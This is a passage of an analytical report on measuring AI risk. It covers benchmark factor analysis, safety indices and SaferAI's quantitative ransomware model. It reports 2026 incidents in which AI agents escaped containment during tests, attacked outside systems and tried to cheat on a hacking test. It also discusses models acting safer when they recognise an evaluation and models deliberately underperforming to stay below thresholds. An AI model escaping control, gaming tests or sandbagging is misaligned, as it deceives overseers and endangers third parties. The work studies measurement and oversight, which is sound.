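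Even without such a test, the checklist is more useful in practice than a bare rating of "medium", because an executive can ask to see the evidence that a team tested its system for bias, and an auditor can check that evidence later.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provided an informal check on Concordia's 2025 ratings, which had rated the GPT and Claude families as consistently low risk, including for loss of control. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI, four developers (Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot AI and OpenAI) ran tests that summer in which their models got onto the open internet despite measures to contain them. Models from three of the four attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both disclosed that their models had entered outside systems without authorisation.

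The incidents do not refute the index. Concordia's first report covered models released by the autumn of 2025, while the OpenAI case, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The conditions also differed, because the models in the incidents were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, and in OpenAI's case they were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. A low rating for an earlier model under ordinary benchmark conditions could have been correct. The rating was also relative to other models and gave no probability of such an incident, so no single incident could contradict it.

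The index may not have covered this kind of failure at all. The 2025 report treated honesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities and intentions. That is sensible, but an honesty test cannot show whether an agent will stay inside its test environment while it pursues a goal. The index also rated models one at a time, whereas two models worked together in the OpenAI case. It covered only released models, so it would have missed a more capable model in use inside a company. Because it rated only models, it did not measure the strength of the test environment, which failed to contain the agents.

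Epoch AI argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. Concordia had also warned in its own report that scores on cyberattack benchmarks were rising fast. Someone who looked only at the combined index for GPT or Claude would have missed the warning in these capability scores, because the index was low.

The AI Safety Index has a similar gap. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places in the Summer 2026 edition, for which the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The incidents do not show that the grades were wrong, because companies that test and disclose more will also have more known incidents. The new indicator on major incidents should allow the next edition to take these events into account, about half a year after they happened.

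## What factor analysis of AI benchmarks has found

Several indices of AI risk start from benchmark scores, so premise 3 can be checked against real data. If the premise holds, benchmarks with the same purpose should rank models in much the same order, and factor analysis should find a shared factor behind their scores. Capability benchmarks come close to this pattern, but safety benchmarks do not.

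### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, opened this line of research by asking whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and applied PCA. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance, and they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated its correlation with each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer throughout. These are some of the results:

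| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
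| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly rose with capability. A company could raise these scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability may still be valid, since more capable models may really be better at recognising moral problems. But the correlation is a problem in a risk index, where capability normally raises the index and safety lowers it. If the safety score is mostly a second measure of capability, the two partly cancel out, and a much more capable model may get about the same index value as its predecessor.

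The negative correlations could also cause a benchmark to enter the index with the wrong sign. ETHICS scores rise with capability, while WMDP scores fall because more capable models know more about weapons. A PCA on these two benchmarks would probably give them opposite signs, as it did with income and low emissions in Mazziotta and Pareto's example.

Even the scoring formula can create a correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to score how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it rewards both accurate answers and well-judged confidence. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

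### Item response theory

Many later studies use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is at the same time. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance. Because each question has its own difficulty, researchers can compare models that answered different questions. On a safety benchmark, the "correct" answer may be a refusal, so "ability" can mean a tendency to refuse.

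### One dominant capability factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Eight test skills such as scientific coding and following instructions. The other four are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools.

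The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 threshold from random data.

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. In the structural test, they did not form a factor of their own once the trend over time was removed from every score. For the predictive test, Zhu predicted the models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. Predictions from the average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and predictions from three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

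The results differ because, with only 96 cases, a second factor has to be strong to pass parallel analysis, whereas a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly but consistently.

Using three factors instead of a single average improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks as well as the economic ones, so the gain is not evidence that economic tasks need a separate ability. The gain also appeared only with linear methods. Methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, did better with the single average. One number is therefore a good summary of these capability scores, though it probably leaves something out.

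A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in its score on the first factor. Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough that the share may not have changed. Some of the trend is real progress, since newer models have better data and training. But anything else that rises over time will also correlate with the factor and could be mistaken for a sign of capability. The length of developers' safety policies, for example, would correlate with it if they grew longer every year.

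### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a capability score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer distinguish between the best models. The ECI addresses this by using item response theory to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. A model can get a score without taking every benchmark, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

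The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, set a record of 136.6 in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since then. At that rate, the record would reach about 165 in September 2026.

The scores have margins of error. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval overlaps with the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6, so small differences between models may not be real.

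The ECI comes close to meeting the requirement in premise 3 for an index whose components largely share one factor. However, it measures only capability, so a model could have the same ECI with or without strong safeguards.

### Several factors among safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a similar structure in safety scores. They tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total, and used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

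| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

A single safety factor fits badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, four times the usual limit of 0.08. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident only that there are at least two, because only some of their criteria support a third.

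Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores have correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with those of the other two benchmarks.

Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The researchers used an oblique rotation, so their method did not force this result.

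An average of all eight benchmarks hides these differences. The mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks is only 0.10, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.47. Five of the benchmarks give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, so a model can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

Index builders could make the refusal benchmarks consistent by reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which raises the mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. But the resulting score would increase with needless refusals, so it would be a worse measure of what most developers want, even though it would do better in factor analysis.

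*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports the same opposition between refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. It covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, with each benchmark labelled by a concept such as reasoning or bias. The researchers excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

Capability benchmarks with the same label usually gave similar rankings, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Some pairs labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" had correlations near or below zero. The agreement among capability benchmarks is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because reasoning benchmarks often correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another.

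### Tests of agents

The case for one safety factor is weaker still for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and had enough results to compare three of the benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the results its tools return, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

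For the 18 models that completed all three, Wang and colleagues ran a PCA on these benchmarks and two tests of general knowledge. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, but it still typically explained about 34% when they shuffled the scores to destroy any real relationship. When they used ranks instead of scores, the first component of the unshuffled data explained only 40.8%, and parallel analysis retained no factors. Leaving out Meta's models reversed the sign of AgentHarm's loading. Wang and colleagues therefore decline to infer a general safety factor.

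One benchmark cannot substitute for another, because the same model can rank very differently on each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm. But it was the second most vulnerable on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

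Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are included. With seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and the share of harmless records recognised on R-Judge was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

### Many dimensions or poor tests

Safety benchmarks may disagree because safety has many dimensions or because some of the benchmarks are poor. There is evidence for both.

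Two studies with different sets of models found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so this pattern reflects a real difference in behaviour. The disagreement among the three agent benchmarks is also unlikely to be random error. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96. Each benchmark therefore measures something consistently, though it may not be the property in the benchmark's name.

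Other results point to flaws in the tests. R-Judge's main score, F1, does not give direct credit for recognising harmless records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, asks questions that the text does not answer, such as which of Maria and John is strong. A model may fail because it is biased or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

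In the same study, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, tended to give similar rankings. Having the same format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept.

This casts some doubt on the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, because the factors exactly match differences in scoring method. Language models grade all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, text matching scores the two on contextual harm, and other automatic classifiers or comparison tools score the two on truthfulness. With only eight benchmarks, the match could be a coincidence. Scoring method also cannot explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction to the other refusal benchmarks, since all four use the same kind of grader.

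Each explanation is probably right for some benchmarks, and factor analysis alone cannot show which. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* does not treat weak correlations as proof of bad design. It gives the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. If safety is formative in this way, the builders of an index that combines several safety benchmarks into one score, as Concordia's does, have to justify each benchmark by its connection to harm, not by its correlations.

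### Models with shared ancestors

Factor analysis normally treats each model as an independent case, but many models are closely related. Alibaba developed 36 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested. Their list also includes models from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Nous Research that, judging by their names, build on Meta's Llama.

Related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose that 134 models come in families of four and that the correlation between relatives is 0.6. For estimating an average, they are worth only about

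134 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 48

independent models. The random data in parallel analysis assume 134 independent cases, so the threshold for keeping a factor would be too low.

Near-duplicate models can also make a factor look weaker than it is. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

Researchers can account for models' shared ancestry by resampling whole families or developers instead of single models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* resamples 31 families. Wang and colleagues resampled developers to estimate the uncertainty in the correlation between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

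Resampling gives more realistic margins of error, but it cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all the models got the same result, so their analysis would have excluded any dangerous request that every model complied with.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more safely when it can tell it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Adding this message to every question in part of HarmBench typically raised the models' estimated ability by 1.69. For a request with a discrimination of 1, that increase would raise a model's chance of refusing from 50% to 84%.

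They then tried to detect the change from the answers alone by checking for unusual patterns, such as a model refusing requests that most models comply with while complying with ones that most refuse. When set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, this check caught more than 90% of the runs in which models were cautious only on certain questions, but 35% of those in which they were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for every kind of run.

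This could help auditors notice a change in a model's behaviour. But the earlier results also come from tests, so the comparison can't expose bad behaviour that has occurred only in real use. The researchers also used instructions to make models cautious, and caution that a model learned in training as a way to evade detection might be harder to spot.

Factor analysis does not correct for models recognising tests. If every model scores ten points higher because it recognises the test, the correlations between benchmarks do not change. If some models are better than others at recognising tests, they may score higher on several benchmarks, and this skill could appear in the analysis as a safety factor.

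### From a score to a probability of catastrophe

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions, which cuts the cost of testing by at least 97%. Developers could then test a model repeatedly during training instead of only before release. But the researchers point out that matching a long test's results with a short one does not show that either test predicts safety in real use.

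Wang and colleagues also compared their safety benchmarks with outside measures, including resistance to jailbreaks and avoidance of blackmail in fictional scenarios. They acknowledge that none of these estimates the harm a model would do in real use.

Item response theory gives a probability, but only of a particular response to a particular question. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests will comply with about 1,000 out of a million. Whether any of those leads to a catastrophe depends on who made the request, what else they needed and whether anyone stopped them, none of which the benchmark measures.

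Epoch AI gives its abstract capability score, the ECI, a concrete meaning by publishing curves that convert an ECI value into the score a model would be expected to get on each benchmark. It can fit these curves because it has real results for many models. A curve from a safety score to the probability of catastrophe would need similar data on catastrophes, and none of these studies has any.

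## Scenario models that take measurements as inputs

Measurements can also serve as inputs to scenarios. In the invented case, the experts doubled their probability for scenario B after a test score rose by 15 points, but the example did not show how to derive the new probability from the score. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a procedure for making such judgements and has tried it on cyberattacks.

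### Joining scenarios to estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into building scenarios and estimating the risk. It finds that AI researchers often develop the two separately. Most of their structured work on scenarios has concerned safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

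The review is one of three linked papers from SaferAI. According to a second, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the review compared risk management in five safety-critical fields and recommended that AI developers borrow methods such as the causal trees engineers use to trace accidents. Nuclear power and aviation both moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment. In American aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

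AI developers have no comparable standard. The 2025 review that scored twelve developers' safety frameworks found that none of the developers publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models. In a 2026 paper that came out of a workshop on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues write that the field rests on a few publications. They outline SaferAI's approach and another that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds.

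### SaferAI's six steps

The third paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sets out the procedure:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, then pick a manageable number of combinations.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers make no significant use of AI.
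4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that give indirect evidence about the factors.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would have if AI systems reached a given level on the indicator.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range for the yearly damage.

For a cyberattack, the factors fit together as

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

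Incident reports could also serve as indicators, but too few involve AI. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI give better evidence than benchmarks, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore chose two cybersecurity benchmarks from 24 candidates. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to find. Both were hard enough in 2025 to separate strong models from weak ones, and analysts could rank their tasks by difficulty.

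An indicator used as an input to a scenario model only has to be informative about one factor in one scenario, which is much easier than measuring risk as a whole. It does not have to pass factor analysis or correlate with other indicators.

### The baseline for one kind of attack

Murray and colleagues built nine models, from amateur email fraud to espionage by leading states. One covers ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this model, the attackers are groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy and lock their data, and hope for an average ransom of about $100,000.

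Murray and colleagues estimate the number of such groups in stages, because nobody keeps a register of them. They start with "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger operator.

| Stage | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | three operators with 150 each, five with 50 each | 700 |
| Organised groups of about ten people | about a third | 200 |
| Groups that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
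| Groups that both lock and copy data | 40% | 32 |
| Groups that break in by the route in this scenario | 29% | about 10 |

With lower and higher assumptions, Murray and colleagues arrive at a range of 1 to 40 groups. The baseline depends heavily on which figures they chose. For example, they assumed that 40% of groups both lock and copy data because that was the most directly usable figure. Other sources in the paper found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but give no figure for how often the attackers also locked the files. Using 80% instead of 40% would have doubled the number of groups.

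The chosen estimate is 200 attempts per group a year, with a range of 75 to 500. It comes from comparing three other estimates. A group of ten probably has the capacity for about 150 attempts a year, past results suggest about 350, and the income a group needs to stay together suggests about 400.

The estimate of 350 attempts may be too high. It assumes three or four successful attacks per person per year, which at a success rate of 10% means about 35 attempts per person and 350 for a group of ten. But some of the underlying records count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate may be a whole group. If so, these records imply about 35 attempts per group, less than half the lower limit of 75.

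Murray and colleagues calculate the probability of success using steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They keep 11, leaving out three that are optional or covered by another step. The attackers have to succeed at every step, and each probability assumes success at the step before. The baseline probability is 70% for gaining higher access rights, 65% for spreading to other computers, and 80% for carrying out the final damage. These three alone multiply to 36%, and the whole attack has about a 10% chance of success.

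The most likely values therefore give 10 × 200 × 0.10 = 200 successful attacks a year. If about 30% of victims pay, as the paper assumes, and the average ransom is $100,000, the groups collect about $6 million a year. Total damage would be higher, since victims also lose business and have to repair their systems.

### Propagating the uncertainty

Multiplying the most likely values can understate the average, because the ranges are lopsided. There could be 30 more groups than expected but only nine fewer. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a curve called a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m*, an upper limit *b* and a mean of

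(a + 4m + b) / 6

If we treat the ranges above as absolute limits for simplicity, the means are 13.5 groups and about 229 attempts per group. If the two uncertainties are independent, the average number of successful attacks is about 309 a year, about 1.5 times the 200 calculated from the most likely values.

A computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to obtain the full range of outcomes. Each round uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the distortion that can come from multiplying different people's medians.

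The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that this kind of attack causes more than a certain amount of damage in a year". A government can weigh this against the cost of a safeguard, which it could not do with an index value.

### Adding AI to the estimate

Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi study to estimate how AI would change these figures. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. For each of ten factors, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor assuming that attackers had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task and all easier ones. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, followed by a group discussion and a second round.

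The experts did not always answer consistently. One gave a value for a factor that was a third of its baseline, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. Experts often expressed more uncertainty when their answers were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

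This work takes experts up to a month part-time per model, so Murray and colleagues had experts do it only for the ransomware model above. For the other eight, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the language model's. Results for the other eight models could be wrong by a similar factor.

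In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and a hypothetical system that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further. Expected damage fell in the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, if it kept the most likely number of groups at 10 but narrowed the range from 1–40 to 5–15, the mean would drop from 13.5 to 10, and the estimated risk would fall by about a quarter.

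Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They offer the numbers as a starting point for other experts to correct, which is realistic because so much of the result depends on one language model.

### What remains subjective

Analysts using this procedure still choose the scenarios by judgement. The categories in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, of which the analysts modelled nine. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. AI raised the risk in seven of the nine models, but because of how the scenarios were chosen, this is not evidence that AI would raise the risk for most cyberattacks.

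The methodology paper acknowledges the bias towards familiar attacks. It says that AI agents could now be the attackers, but predicts that such scenarios will be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The incidents of July and August 2026, in which AI agents attacked other companies' systems during tests, fell within that period. None of the nine models covers them, because all nine have human attackers. The incidents may still have caused only a small share of the damage in that period, but they show that a list of scenarios can become incomplete within a year.

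The link between a benchmark score and a factor also depends on opinion. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connect the two. The link is especially weak for steps such as deceiving a company's staff, which neither benchmark tests. A language model ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, though an expert checked part of the ranking.

Some evidence suggests that expert review catches mistakes. In one test, SaferAI's researchers falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a reviewer. He objected to all three. However, the test involved only one reviewer, and a deliberately false number may be easier to spot than an honest mistake.

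The models also leave out factors that could greatly change their risk estimates. They hold defences constant while attackers improve, and they assume that attackers can get round any safeguards in the AI system. They all also assume that benchmark results show what the system can do, so every model will understate the risk if testers fail to bring out the system's abilities or the system deliberately underperforms. According to the methodology paper, this shared source of error would probably matter more than any other factor if it were included.

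### Narrow questions and broad ones

An alternative is to describe an AI system to experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. SaferAI's researchers prefer narrower questions because each is easier to think about and to connect with a benchmark. Experts answering a broad question have to combine many things in their heads, and their answers may differ only because they pictured different attacks.

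Narrow questions also show where an increase in risk comes from. Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose AI leads to 1.2 times as many groups, 1.5 times as many attempts per group and twice the chance of success, with the damage per attack unchanged. The total rises by a factor of 3.6, and the share due to the chance of success is

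ln 2 / ln 3.6 ≈ 54%

The extra attempts account for 32% and the extra groups for 14%. In this case a defender would have good reason to focus on making attacks fail. In the actual models no single factor dominated, but the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

However, splitting a question can remove information. The methodology paper acknowledges that experts can allow for routes analysts haven't listed when asked whether attackers will get into a network, but not when asked about a single route. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen.

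Interactions between factors are a more serious difficulty. Suppose AI doubles the success rate in the ransomware model to 20%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then carry out 400 successful attacks a year. But higher profits might attract another ten groups, which would raise the total to 800. Victims might then spend more on security and push the success rate down to 12%, leaving 480. An expert who estimates the total directly can account for these effects, at least roughly. SaferAI's models do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success.

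Experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but this is a weak reason for asking such questions. Experts who agree on every factor but disagree about the total must disagree about how the factors combine. Using one formula for everyone hides that disagreement without resolving it.

The best way to use both methods is probably to ask one group the narrow questions and another group the broad one. A large difference between their results would be a reason to look for a missing factor. For ransomware, real attacks could eventually show which group was closer. The methodology paper suggests registering predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers. It also describes a prediction that security firms could check: once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group should carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and copy data. Even if such attacks increased,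 it would be hard to tell which AI system was responsible, because new ones appear so often. EPSS's short-term predictions are much easier to check.

### Catastrophes without a baseline

The ransomware model starts from attacks that already happen, so its method is harder to apply to kinds of attack that do not currently occur. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs sabotaging a uranium-processing plant. The baseline has no such attackers or attempts, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Experts would have to guess the absolute number of attacks that AI would make possible, which is harder than estimating how much AI would add to an existing number. A world without AI provides no baseline at all for scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

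The method also probably underestimates the most extreme outcomes. Experts give a range for the average damage, not for the worst single event, and it is hard to account by intuition for a rare attack that costs a thousand times more than a typical one. SaferAI's researchers recommend modelling such events separately. The nine models also count only economic damage, and their scenarios are too narrow to add up to total cyber risk.

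Analysts can still use measurements in a model of a catastrophe. The methodology paper describes work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science students who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The experiment would measure one step, but analysts would have to judge how many people would want to cause an epidemic and how likely they would be to succeed outside a laboratory.

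### Thresholds that trigger a safeguard

An indicator can also be useful without being converted into a probability. A developer can promise to introduce a particular safeguard, such as restricting who may use a model, if the model reaches a certain score. If the developer publishes the score, outsiders can see whether it kept its promise. Murray and colleagues describe this "if-then" approach as typical of leading AI developers.

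The threshold has to leave enough time to act. Suppose experts believe that models become dangerous at 60 points on a test, that scores rise by four points a month, and that the developer tests every three months. A threshold of 50 would be too high, because a model could score 49 at one test and 61 at the next, so the threshold would have to be 48 or lower. If the safeguard takes two months to introduce, the threshold would have to be no higher than 40. If the test can also understate a model's ability by five points, the limit would fall to 35.

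The developer also needs to have specified the safeguard beforehand and to know that it works. Otherwise, people will still have to argue about what to do once a model reaches the threshold. The test has to measure something that the harm requires. A model might score highly on a test of general knowledge long before or long after it could help anyone make a weapon.

Even with all this in place, the threshold may be wrong. In the example, the 60 points came from experts' judgement. If the real danger begins at 45, a threshold of 35 gives too little warning. If it begins at 90, the developer restricts a useful product needlessly and may be tempted to abandon the system. Two capabilities can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, so a model might stay below every threshold and still pose a serious risk.

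Choosing a threshold also implies a judgement about probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and is meant to prevent a loss of $1 billion. On cost alone, it is worth introducing only if it reduces the chance of that loss by at least one percentage point. Someone who sets the threshold at 40 instead of 50 is in effect claiming that the safeguard already achieves that reduction at 40. A scenario model can make this claim explicit, which is a reason to use one when setting the threshold, even if nobody consults it afterwards.

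Thresholds also give developers an incentive to keep their scores artificially low. If a score of 40 would force a company to delay a product, it could try to stay below 40 by putting little effort into the test, or by training the model to do badly on the kinds of task in the test while leaving related abilities intact. Outside testers with unpublished tasks would make this harder. Adding more tests would help less if the company, or the model itself, could lower all the scores in the same way.
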